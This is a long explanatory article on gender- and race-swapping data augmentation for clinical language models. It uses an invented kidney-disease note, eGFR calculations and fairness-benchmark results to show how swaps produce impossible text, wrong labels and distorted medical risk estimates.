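Training on race-swapped notes is rarer still. The closest example comes from software that removes people's names from notes before hospitals share them. For *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023) tested nine such tools and found that they recognise some groups' names better than others. On average, the tools found rare names associated with white people more reliably than more common names associated with Asian people.

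To reduce the gap between groups, the researchers filled 1,000 clinical notes with 160 names that varied by race, gender and popularity, and trained two of the tools further on them. They then tested the tools on different notes with different names. One tool, NeuroNER, found 97.8% of names, up from 95.3%. Its racial bias, measured as the average difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, fell from 4.4 percentage points to 1.9. When the training notes contained only popular names, its overall rate dropped to 86.5% and the bias rose to 6.5 points, so the improvement came from the variety of names rather than the extra training.

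The second tool, spaCy, improved much more overall, from 62.3% to 95.0%, but its racial bias hardly changed and its small gender bias grew. Name removal is still a favourable case for swapping, because the label stays correct after a swap. "Smith" and "Ngo" are both names that the software should remove, whoever the patient is. A diagnosis may not stay correct when the patient's attributes are swapped.

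Notes also reveal race in ways that swapping names or racial terms would not change. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes at two hospitals, then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. Given one patient of each race, the best models could tell which was which 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other. Forty-two physicians could not identify race accurately from the same redacted notes.

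Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others seem to come from how nurses examine and describe people. Mentions of bruising and redness pointed to a white patient, although nurses should record both for everyone. In one test, Adam and colleagues added the words "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a Black patient whose mother was visiting, and the model changed its prediction from Black to white.

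## Why does swapping produce impossible or misleading clinical text?

A program that swaps gender words will turn "she has hot flashes because of menopause" into "he has hot flashes because of menopause". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to warn that naive swapping creates unrealistic text, and credits it to the 2019 review by Sun and colleagues. But that review never mentions menopause. Its example is "he gave birth", which it credits to *Analyze, Detect and Remove Gender Stereotyping from Bollywood Movies* (Madaan, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), a study of Hindi films, and neither example comes from a patient's notes.

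Only the last word of the menopause sentence is wrong. Men do get hot flashes, for example during hormone treatment for prostate cancer, so "he has hot flashes" could come from a real record. The swap changes the patient from a woman to a man but keeps a cause that requires ovaries. News articles seldom contain sentences like this, but doctors write mostly about bodies, and one patient's record can contain several.

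### A swapped patient note

The invented note below describes a 60-year-old woman and belongs to a phenotyping training set, where it is labeled "chronic kidney disease present". The swapping program ignores capital letters and uses a typical list of pronouns, titles, family words and pairs such as "boy" and "girl".

| Original note | After the swap |
|---|---|
| 60F, G3P2, tired for a month. | (unchanged) |
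| Ms Hale is a retired teacher and says she sleeps badly. | Mr Hale is a retired teacher and says he sleeps badly. |
| She had a hysterectomy at 48 for fibroids. | He had a hysterectomy at 48 for fibroids. |
| She had breast cancer at 52. | He had breast cancer at 52. |
| Her mother had a heart attack at 60. | His father had a heart attack at 60. |
| Her daughter is pregnant with a boy. | His son is pregnant with a girl. |
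| Heart scan: mild MS. | Heart scan: mild MR. |
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, same as six months ago. No protein in urine. | (unchanged) |
| **Label:** chronic kidney disease present | **Label:** chronic kidney disease present |

CDA works as intended on the sentence about the retired teacher. All the other lines have problems, some of which are hard to see.

#### Anatomy and abbreviations

A hysterectomy removes the womb, so "he had a hysterectomy" is false of almost every man. The word isn't on the swap list, and it has no good male counterpart. Pairing it with "prostatectomy" would change Mr Hale's operation to one for a different disease, and the note would still list fibroids, which grow in the womb, as the reason for it.

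The abbreviations in the first line contradict the rest of the swapped note. Doctors write "60F" for a 60-year-old female and "G3P2" for three pregnancies and two births. Neither contains a listed word, so both stay in the note and describe Mr Hale as a woman who has had three pregnancies. The short list that Sogancioglu and colleagues used would catch "Sex: F" but miss "60F". Adding a bare "F" would catch more cases, but it would also change a temperature of 98.6 F to 98.6 M. A model can still infer the original sex from the abbreviations left unchanged, so the swapped copy doesn't really give it an example of a man with this history.

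No list could include every term of this kind. Minot and colleagues found that 32.2% of the distinct words in the MIMIC-III notes about women never appear in the notes about men. Many of these are probably misspellings or rare words that have nothing to do with sex, but CDA would copy all but the few listed words into notes about "men".

The heart scan shows the opposite mistake, where the program swaps a term that has nothing to do with gender. Here "MS" stands for mitral stenosis, a valve that doesn't open far enough, and "MR" stands for mitral regurgitation, a valve that leaks. Because the program ignores capitals, it treats "MS" as the title "Ms" and changes it to "MR", which gives the patient a different heart disease. A case-sensitive program would avoid this error, but it would miss "MS HALE" in a heading.

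#### Rare diseases and relatives

About one in a hundred breast cancer cases occurs in men, so the sentence about Mr Hale's cancer could be true. But if a hospital has 1,000 notes about breast cancer, 990 of them about women, CDA turns them into 1,000 notes about women and 1,000 about men. Any of these notes might describe a real patient, so nobody could find the false ones by reading them one at a time, but together they make the disease look equally common in both sexes.

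The program also swaps people other than the patient. In Sun and colleagues' example of how the method is supposed to work, "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". Which parent the sentence mentions makes no difference for coreference, but it can in a family history. Doctors usually count a parent's heart attack as early, and so as a warning for the children, if it happened before 55 in a father or before 65 in a mother. Ms Hale, whose mother had a heart attack at 60, therefore has a family history of early heart disease, but Mr Hale, whose father had one at the same age, doesn't.

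In the line about the daughter, the program changes the sex of both the daughter and the unborn child. Anyone would notice the pregnant son, but the change to the baby's sex is easier to overlook, and it can matter medically. In a family that carries haemophilia, for instance, a boy is much more likely than a girl to have the disease.

### Numbers that depend on sex

The swap leaves the creatinine result unchanged because it contains no gender word, but 1.2 means something different for a man. Creatinine is a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and leaves the body through the kidneys. Men have more muscle on average, so the same blood level usually indicates worse kidney function in a woman.

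Laboratories convert creatinine into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Many use an equation from *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021). Inker and colleagues developed it with data from 8,254 people in ten studies. Earlier equations had used age, sex and race, and the new one dropped race but kept the other two. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a reference page from the US government's kidney institute, gives it as

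$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\frac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\frac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012 \text{ [if female]}$$

where $S$ is the creatinine level in mg/dL. The constant $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A creatinine level of 1.2 is above both values of $\kappa$, so the factor with $\alpha$ equals 1 and drops out. For Ms Hale, the result is

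$$142 \times \left(\frac{1.2}{0.7}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{60} \times 1.012 \approx 51.8$$

and for Mr Hale it is

$$142 \times \left(\frac{1.2}{0.9}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{60} \approx 69.2$$

KDIGO's *Top 10 Takeaways for Nephrologists on Evaluation* (2024), a summary of the international guideline, defines chronic kidney disease as an abnormality of kidney structure or function that lasts more than three months and has implications for health. According to Lippincott NursingCenter's *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), either an eGFR below 60 or a marker of kidney damage, such as protein in the urine, meets the definition if it lasts long enough. Ms Hale's eGFR is below 60 and her creatinine has stayed the same for six months, so her label is correct. Mr Hale's eGFR is above 60, and nothing else in his note suggests kidney damage, but CDA still gives him the diagnosis because it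 copies the label.

Other patients' notes have the same problem as Ms Hale's. Whenever creatinine is above 0.9, the equation gives a woman about 75% of the eGFR it gives a man of the same age and creatinine. Changing the patient from a woman to a man therefore raises the implied eGFR by about a third, which moves any value between about 45 and 60 above the threshold. Changing a man to a woman moves any value between 60 and about 80 below it.

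| Creatinine at age 60 (mg/dL) | eGFR, woman | eGFR, man | Same side of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64 | 86 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 52 | 69 | No |
| 1.4 | 43 | 58 | Yes |

At this age, the two sexes fall on opposite sides of the threshold for any creatinine level between about 1.06 and 1.35. If the diagnosis depends on eGFR alone, a model that gives the same answer to both members of such a pair would have a flip rate of zero, but it must be wrong about one of them.

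Men's notes rewritten as women's could do the most harm. If the original note describes a healthy man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.2, the swapped note describes a woman with the same result and the label "no kidney disease", although her eGFR would be 52. After CDA, the training data contains women like Ms Hale with both labels. The model might then learn one threshold for both sexes, and so miss early kidney disease in women and report it in healthy men.

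Some notes state the eGFR as well as the creatinine. If Ms Hale's note said "eGFR 52", the swapped version would contradict itself, because a 60-year-old man with that eGFR would have a creatinine of about 1.5. To describe a man with the same kidney function, the program would have to change 1.2 to 1.5, which it can't do with a word list.

Sex also affects some test results more than others. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. In NIDDK's equations, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than a man's with creatinine alone, 16% lower with both substances and 7% lower with cystatin C alone. NIDDK prefers the combined test, especially when the result is close to a value that decides treatment. Pottel, Björk and colleagues left sex out entirely in *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR without the Inclusion of Race and Sex*. Their equation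 was more accurate than the commonly used ones in groups of patients from Europe, the United States and Africa. Swapping the patient's sex wouldn't change that equation's result. A program therefore can't tell whether a number is safe to copy without knowing which test produced it and how the laboratory interprets it.

Numbers can also reveal a patient's gender. Minot and colleagues give body weight as an example, so they removed numbers from their notes before the analysis. Their experiments therefore can't show how a model handles a result like Ms Hale's creatinine.

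### What a model learns from the swapped notes

CDA removes the association between "she" and "hysterectomy" along with the one between "he" and "doctor", because it treats every word that isn't on the swap list the same way and has no step for deciding whether an association is a prejudice or a fact. If 98 of 100 sentences about hysterectomies contain "she" and the other two contain "he", adding a swapped copy of every sentence results in 100 with "she" and 100 with "he".

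Some other methods include that decision. Sun and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues that first sorts words into gender-specific and gender-neutral, then removes the gender component only from the neutral words. CDA also sorts words, since someone has to write the list, but its default is the reverse. Listed words such as "niece" keep their gender, and every other word, including "hysterectomy" and "prostate", loses its association with gender.

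If a note begins with "Mr" or "Ms", a model trained this way can still continue with the matching pronoun, because the program swaps the two together. But the model loses the link between medical terms and the patient's sex, which matters when either is the only clue to the other. With no other clue, it would be about as likely to call a hysterectomy patient "he" as "she". It would also have trouble with abbreviations such as "PID", which can stand for pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the womb and nearby organs, or for a prolapsed intervertebral disc. In ordinary notes, a nearby "he" makes the disc almost certain. After CDA, each meaning appears equally often with "he" and "she", so the pronoun no longer helps.

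The damage could be worse if developers also swapped medical papers. A false patient note adds one false case, but swapping a paper can reverse its claims about women or men in general. Minot and colleagues cite research which found that women have higher excess mortality than men when receiving care for heart attacks, even after adjusting for treatment. A program that swaps "women" and "men" would add a copy in which men have the higher mortality. A model trained on both versions would see each claim equally often, so the evidence of a real inequality would cancel out.

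These counts are equal in the training text, but a model that has already learned from ordinary text may change much less. Parihar and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 the beginnings of test sentences about gender and ranking about 200 gendered words by how likely the model was to choose each one next. Before CDA, the top 20 most often contained 7 male words and 13 female ones. After CDA, the most common split was 8 and 12, even though they had picked the version of the model whose stereotype score was closest to the ideal. A pretrained model would probably also keep some of its link between "she" and "hysterectomy", but only because the training had not fully worked, so it would keep some of its stereotypes too.

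### Realism, labels and medical knowledge

A bad swap can make the text unrealistic, make the label wrong, or teach the model something false about medicine. These harms don't always occur together, as four lines from Mr Hale's note show.

| Swapped line | Looks wrong? | Consistent with the kidney label? | What many such notes would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sleeps badly | No | Yes | Nothing false |
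| He had a hysterectomy at 48 | Yes | Yes | Men have hysterectomies as often as women |
| He had breast cancer at 52 | No | Yes | Men get breast cancer as often as women |
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | No | No | A creatinine of 1.2 means the same in both sexes |

Which harm matters most depends on what the model is for. Unrealistic text is a direct problem for a model that writes notes. A note about Mr Hale's hysterectomy does little harm to a classifier that only detects depression, because the label doesn't depend on the operation. A wrong label is serious for that classifier, even if every sentence reads well. False medical knowledge is the hardest harm to predict, because it may only show up when someone uses the model for a different task.

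The most visible errors are therefore not necessarily the worst. A doctor checking the swapped notes would notice the hysterectomy and the pregnant son but would probably miss the problem with the creatinine.

### Transgender and intersex patients

Much of what looks impossible in Mr Hale's note could be true of a transgender man. Some transgender men have hysterectomies, and some become pregnant. A transgender woman can have prostate cancer. Intersex patients have bodies that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. For example, a few boys are born with a womb as well as testes, and surgeons sometimes remove the womb. So "he had a hysterectomy" can be true, and Qian and colleagues kept similar mismatches in PANDA to include transgender people.

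Some transgender men have hysterectomies, so a sentence about a man's hysterectomy isn't always an error, but the swapped notes are still unrealistic. A transgender man's record often mentions testosterone, a change of name or other details of his transition. The swap adds none of these, because it only changes the listed words in a note about a woman. It also produces far too many such patients, since after CDA the training text describes as many hysterectomies in men as in women.

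CDA can also distort the records of real transgender patients. If a transgender man's note correctly uses "he", the program adds a copy that uses "she". That copy looks like an ordinary note about a woman, so nobody checking for strange text would remove it. CDS would also delete the original in about half of cases.

The kidney calculation shows why we can't tell what is true from the text alone. According to NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, current eGFR equations use the sex assigned at birth. The equation gives Mr Hale an eGFR of 52 if he is a transgender man, which makes his label correct, and 69 if he isn't, which makes it wrong. "60F" and "G3P2", which looked like contradictions, would also make sense in a transgender man's record. Testosterone usually builds muscle, which can raise creatinine, so the female version of the equation might not fit him well either. A doctor could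 find out which description applies to a real patient, but Mr Hale doesn't exist, so neither description can be confirmed.

After swapping, the whole record should describe a patient who could exist, and such patients should be about as common in the training text as they are in life. This is a better test than whether a single sentence is possible. "He had breast cancer" can be true of a real patient, but swapping makes men with breast cancer more common in the text than they are in life.

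### How common the errors are and what they cost

A few strange sentences may do little harm in a large corpus. Suppose 200 of 10,000 notes describe women who have had hysterectomies, and no other notes mention the operation. CDA adds about 200 false notes about men who have had hysterectomies, which make up 1% of the resulting 20,000. A test that averages over all the notes might not show their effect.

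But those 200 notes are half of the model's training text on hysterectomies. The same is true of any term that applies to only one sex, however rare, so a low error rate for the whole corpus is a poor measure of what the model learns on these subjects. CDA at least keeps every true note, whereas CDS would replace about 100 of the 200 true notes with false ones.

Published figures on how often swapping produces impossible or misleading text in real patient notes are hard to find. Ive and colleagues rejected swapping because they expected unrealistic combinations of symptoms, but didn't count any. The research behind "he gave birth" doesn't help either, since Sun and colleagues note that Madaan and colleagues provided no measure of how well their swaps worked.

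The closest measurements come from general text. An expert disagreed with about 7% of the labels in a sample of Qian and colleagues' rewritten examples. Those examples came from standard language tasks, where few answers depend on a person's body, so the rate for patient notes could be much higher.

There is slightly more evidence on whether CDA harms a model's performance, but it is just as indirect. The models that lost language ability after CDA in Parihar and colleagues' study were trained on news commentary, not patient notes. Their main test of that ability also uses everyday sentences, so a model could do well on it even after losing every link between women and hysterectomies.

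## When should a patient's sex or race change the answer?

Mr Hale got a wrong diagnosis of kidney disease because the note gave only a test result that means different things in men and women. If Ms Hale's doctor had written "known chronic kidney disease, stage 3", the label would have been right for both. So whether CDA can safely copy a label depends partly on whether the task is extraction or prediction. In extraction, the model only has to find a condition that the note states. In prediction, the model estimates something that the note doesn't state, such as an undiagnosed disease or the chance of a return to hospital.

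A patient's sex shouldn't change what a model extracts from a clinical note. "No history of diabetes" means the same thing about a man as about a woman. Even if a swap produces an impossible sentence, such as "he has fibroids", the correct label is still "fibroids present". In prediction, though, the patient's sex can be evidence.

Phenotyping often mixes the two tasks. In the notes that Sogancioglu and colleagues used, a prescription for an antidepressant was enough for the depression label. Doctors also prescribe some antidepressants for menopausal hot flashes, so if a note lists one of these drugs without a reason and the patient is a 52-year-old woman, hot flashes are another possible explanation.

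### What swapping does to a predicted risk

Suppose a disease affects 1% of women and 0.01% of men, roughly the ratio for breast cancer, and a certain finding multiplies the odds of having it by 10. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the finding are

$$\text{women: } 10 \times \frac{1}{99} = \frac{10}{99} \qquad\qquad \text{men: } 10 \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} = \frac{10}{9{,}999}$$

Odds of 10 to 99 correspond to a probability of 10/109, so a woman with the finding has a risk of about 9.2%, compared with about 0.1% for a man with the finding.

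Suppose the training data contains a million notes about women and a million about men. The finding appears in half of the patients with the disease and in 5% of those without it, regardless of sex.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Disease and finding | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Finding but no disease | 49,500 | 49,995 | 99,495 |
| Risk if the finding is present | 9.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

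After CDA, all 5,050 cases appear in both the "she" notes and the "he" notes. If nothing else in the notes reveals sex, a model that learns this data perfectly will predict a 4.8% risk for everyone with the finding. That is about half the true risk for a woman and 48 times the true risk for a man. The model's flip rate is zero, and its predictions are right on average, so a test that pools the two sexes won't detect the error.

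If doctors order a scan whenever the risk is above 5%, they scan 54,500 women and find 5,000 cases using the correct figures. Using the swapped model, which gives everyone a risk of 4.8%, they scan nobody. If they order scans above 3% instead, using the swapped model means they also scan 50,045 men and find 50 more cases.

The shared figure also depends on who is in the training data. At a hospital where nine in ten patients are men, CDA would push both risk estimates towards 1.1%.

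Swapping does much less harm when a disease's prevalence differs less between the sexes. *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare* (Agmon, Gillis and colleagues, 2022) reports that 9.2% of women and 10.6% of men in the records of Maccabi, a large Israeli health provider, have diabetes. A finding that multiplied the odds of diabetes by 10 would give risks of 50% and 54%. CDA would replace both with about 52%, which would change few medical decisions.

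### When the records are wrong about women

The Bayes calculation assumes that 1% and 0.01% are the true rates. But rates taken from medical records include only diagnosed cases, and doctors don't diagnose everyone who is ill. If they miss a disease more often in women, a model that learns the recorded difference will also miss it more often in women.

Heart disease is the usual example. Women make up 24% of the Maccabi patients diagnosed with an acute heart attack. Men have more heart attacks, especially before old age, but unequal care may also contribute to the gap. Minot and colleagues cite research that found doctors treat men for coronary artery disease more often than women when their symptoms are equally severe. The higher excess mortality among women treated for heart attacks also suggests unequal care.

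Suppose a pattern of symptoms means a heart attack in 20% of patients of either sex, but doctors recognise 90% of the men's heart attacks and only 60% of the women's. The labels then show a risk of 18% for men and 12% for women. A model trained on them will predict a lower risk for women, and if doctors order fewer tests for women as a result, the gap will be wider in the next set of records. The case for invariance is strongest here, because the difference between the sexes exists only in the labels.

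Even here, CDA doesn't recover the true risk. With equal numbers of men and women, it would give both a risk of 15%, raising the figure for women by three points and lowering it for men by three. Both figures are still too low, because swapping can't add the missed diagnoses.

Treating the sexes alike can also cause underdiagnosis. Blood tests for heart attacks measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Healthy women usually have less of it than healthy men, so a single threshold can miss heart attacks in women. Some laboratories use a lower threshold for women, but a model required to give the same answer for both sexes couldn't apply it.

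In both the breast cancer and heart attack examples, the training data shows only that the recorded rates differ. To find out why, researchers need evidence from outside the records, such as a study that gives every patient the same tests whatever their doctor suspects.

### Learning more from research on women

Agmon and colleagues argue that doctors and models should use gender in diagnosis and prescribing, and that the problem is how little medical research covers women. Their example is zolpidem, a sleeping drug. A study found only after the drug went on sale that women clear it from the body more slowly than men, which can impair their driving the next morning.

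Researchers compared the share of women in clinical trials with the share among Maccabi patients. Women were 51% of the patients with liver cirrhosis but only 30% of the participants in trials on it. They were overrepresented in trials on fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, making up 92% of the participants but 56% of the patients.

The team then trained word embeddings on 16,772 abstracts of clinical trials, weighting each abstract by the number of women in the trial. They left out abstracts of trials with no women and included those with 1 to 10 women once, those with 11 to 100 ten times, and those with more than 100 twenty times. Unlike swapping, this changes how often a finding appears in the training text but not the finding itself. They trained a baseline model on one copy of every abstract.

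They tested both sets of embeddings on three tasks. Two of the scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task, for female patients | Baseline | Weighted towards women |
|---|---|---|
| Which diseases tend to occur together (AUROC) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Length of hospital stay (average error in days) | 4.66 | 4.59 |
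| Return to intensive care or death within 30 days (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.69 |

On the first task, the weighted embeddings did significantly better for 77 of 265 diseases and significantly worse for only two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis. The gains on the other two tasks were small.

The results support adding more text about women, but they are weaker evidence on whether a model should use a patient's sex. In the hospital tasks, both models received the patient's gender as a separate input, so neither was invariant to it. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to women. The average error in predicting men's hospital stays fell too, from 4.64 to 4.60 days, and the weights favour large trials of any kind because they depend on the number of women rather than their share. The first task also took its correct answers from recorded diagnoses, so if doctors underdiagnose a disease in women,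 a model scores better by reproducing their omissions more accurately.

### Measuring whether a model notices real differences

Most fairness tests can't detect the harm in the Bayes example. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as bias. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on those 32.

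They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In each set, the answer differs between two groups for half the questions and is the same for the rest. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country, or when US law lets an employer consider religion. The other four depend on values, such as whether one insult does more harm than another.

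Let $A$ be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 in a set where the groups differ, on which the model picks the right group. Let $W$ be the number of the other 1,000 on which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad\qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness, which is the share of real differences it finds. A model that finds 600 of 1,000 real differences and reports 200 that don't exist scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for the share of its reported differences that are real.

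Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom more than 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly named an occupation in which women were overrepresented would switch to answering that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

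Newer models still tend to treat groups equally by default. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they can often do better if asked in two steps. The model first decides whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then answers the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and four sets of questions, this method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have the ability but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In some cases, however, giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not improve its final answer, or made it worse.

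None of this was tested on medicine. Wang and colleagues list medical reasons for treating groups differently among the situations they left out. Zhang and colleagues used only the four sets about values, dropping the factual ones because a wrong answer there might show only that the model didn't know the fact. The reason for the error matters less to a patient, who gets the wrong answer either way. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) train for invariance only on prompts where demographic details are irrelevant.

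### Whether the text causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what invariance requires of a model's predictions. They call a model $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if the attribute had been $z$ and everything else had stayed fixed. The consequences depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

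A film reviewer decides on a star rating and writes a review to explain it, so the label causes the text. An invariant model's predictions must then be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label, a condition called "equalized odds." When shoppers vote on whether a review is helpful, they react to what it says, so the text causes the label. In that case, if the attribute and the label are linked only by a shared cause, the predictions must be independent of the attribute altogether. This condition, demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group.

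Medical notes can fit either pattern. If a model predicts the disease itself, the label causes the text, because the disease causes the symptoms that a doctor writes down. But if the label is a judgment made by someone who read the note, as in the data that Sogancioglu and colleagues used, the text causes the label.

The two conditions usually conflict. In the Bayes example, a model that flags everyone with the finding has equalized odds, because in each sex it catches half of the cases and flags 5% of healthy patients. But it flags 5.45% of women and 5.00% of men, so it doesn't have demographic parity.

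Developers can enforce either condition without swapped text by adding a penalty to the training error. Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they added a meaningless ending to "the" and "a" to carry a hidden attribute, then trained BERT to predict the star rating. Changing the endings altered 1.4% of the model's answers with the penalty that matched the causal direction, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty. In a second experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, and the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

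CDA avoids the choice between penalties by showing the model both versions of each text. But the swapped texts must be close to the real $X(z)$, and swapped medical notes may not be. If Ms Hale had been a man with the same kidneys, the creatinine in the note would have been higher. A model that uses the standard kidney equation would give the same diagnosis for both notes, but only because it takes sex into account. A model trained on word swaps learns to ignore sex, so it treats the two notes differently. As with the insurer and the red cars, ignoring the word can make a model less fair in the deeper sense.

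Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious, so their theory doesn't settle whether invariance is desirable. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model wherever the link between attribute and label is different. This is useful when the link comes from how a hospital selects its patients. For example, the gap between men and women in the training notes on alcohol abuse might be quite different at another hospital. But a link that comes from anatomy will be much the same at every hospital, so a model that ignores it will be less accurate at all of them.

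### Can a word swap change someone's sex?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing a person's sex or race while keeping everything else fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this objection to causal diagrams, which show sex as a separate item with arrows to its effects. In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women applied more often to competitive departments. The usual diagram of this case treats sex as a cause of the choice of department.

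Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the belief that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society, not a separate effect of having a certain body. Similarly, they say, belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or an effect of it. If every Catholic gave up the Pope and Sunday Mass, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. For the same reason, they think nobody can change a person's sex in a counterfactual while keeping everything else the same.

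Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a similar case about race. Some theorists think races don't exist, and others think societies created them through history and power. On either view, one can't switch a person's race and leave the rest of the person alone. The swap would therefore have to rely on the theory that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart call scientifically outdated. They also reject the suggestion that an experiment could change only how others perceive someone's race, since people don't agree on what they are perceiving.

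Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with names that sounded either Black or white, and counted the replies. They changed only a signal of the applicant's race, to what it would probably have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group. This works only if employers read the signal as intended, so the researchers left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which survey respondents didn't recognise as such. Weinberger argues that the test can detect discrimination even if race is a social construct.

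The same defence applies to using swapped notes as a test. If a model changes its answer when "she" becomes "he", it is sensitive to those words, whatever sex really is. The result is harder to interpret when the rest of the note contradicts the new pronoun, as "G3P2" does in Mr Hale's case, because the model then has conflicting information about the patient's sex.

The defence doesn't extend as easily to training. A test only has to show that the answer changed, whereas CDA trains the model on the assumption that it should not have changed. That is a medical assumption, and the swap provides no evidence for it. A later version of the objection, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, accepts that experiments can test for discrimination, but holds that they always rest on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment is. For a medical model, fair treatment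 depends largely on whether the patient's sex or race really affects the disease, the test or the drug.

### Race and the kidney equations

Doctors have already debated whether a patient's race should change a clinical estimate. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied estimated kidney function (eGFR) by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine, on average, than others with the same measured kidney function. Many doctors attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak.

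The adjustment raised Black patients' eGFR, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. A patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 would qualify, but the multiplier raised a Black patient's 18 to 20.9, so that patient could not start until the disease got worse.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended the new equation by Inker and colleagues, which leaves race out. This is invariance in practice, and it has the same kind of drawback as in the Bayes example. Inker and colleagues found that the new equation typically underestimates kidney function by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. The old one overestimated it by 3.7 units in Black patients and by 0.5 in everyone else. The change therefore reversed the direction of the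 error for Black patients, who are now more likely to be diagnosed and referred early than late, and made the estimates for other patients less accurate.

The new equation kept sex, and leaving it out would have caused a larger error. Race also predicts physiology less reliably than sex does, because a category such as "Black" covers people of very different ancestry, and the old equation had no obvious category for a patient with one Black and one white parent. Measuring cystatin C reduces the need for either adjustment.

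For this calculation, then, it is now safe to swap race words but not gender words. However, older notes may contain eGFRs that a laboratory adjusted for race, and a program that changes "Black" to "white" would leave the adjusted number in place.

The kidney equations don't rule out using race in other medical answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart note, without endorsing the practice, that medical researchers often consider the use of race acceptable, for example in prostate cancer screening. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities. Gaps in patient records can cause this. If doctors record Black patients' family histories less completely, "no family history of bowel cancer" is less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one, but a model trained on race-swapped notes would learn to treat it as equally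 reassuring for both.

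## Can unrealistic swaps be filtered out or avoided?

The easiest way to avoid a sentence like "he had a hysterectomy" is to leave notes about hysterectomies out of the swap. Rickman left out care records that mentioned sex-specific body parts, and Benkirane and colleagues left out cases about pregnancy. This takes only a word list and a short program, but such a list misses a lot.

### Excluding notes by keyword or code

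Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published one word list in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a benchmark that tests how language models advise patients. They excluded every case that contained a listed word before swapping the patient's gender. The list covers pregnancy, reproductive anatomy, genitals, conditions such as endometriosis, sex-specific cancers, hormones, and operations such as vasectomy. This left 166 of 195 questions that patients had posted on Reddit and 59 of 100 questions from cancer patients.

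This list would exclude Ms Hale's note because it contains "hysterectomy", "fibroids", "breast" and "pregnant". But another woman's kidney note might mention only her age, tiredness and creatinine. The list includes none of these, nor any other laboratory value, so the program would swap the note and copy a label that may now be wrong. A haemoglobin of 11 g/dL, as in one of the benchmark's sample cases, counts as anaemia in either sex, but 12.5 would usually count as anaemia only in a man.

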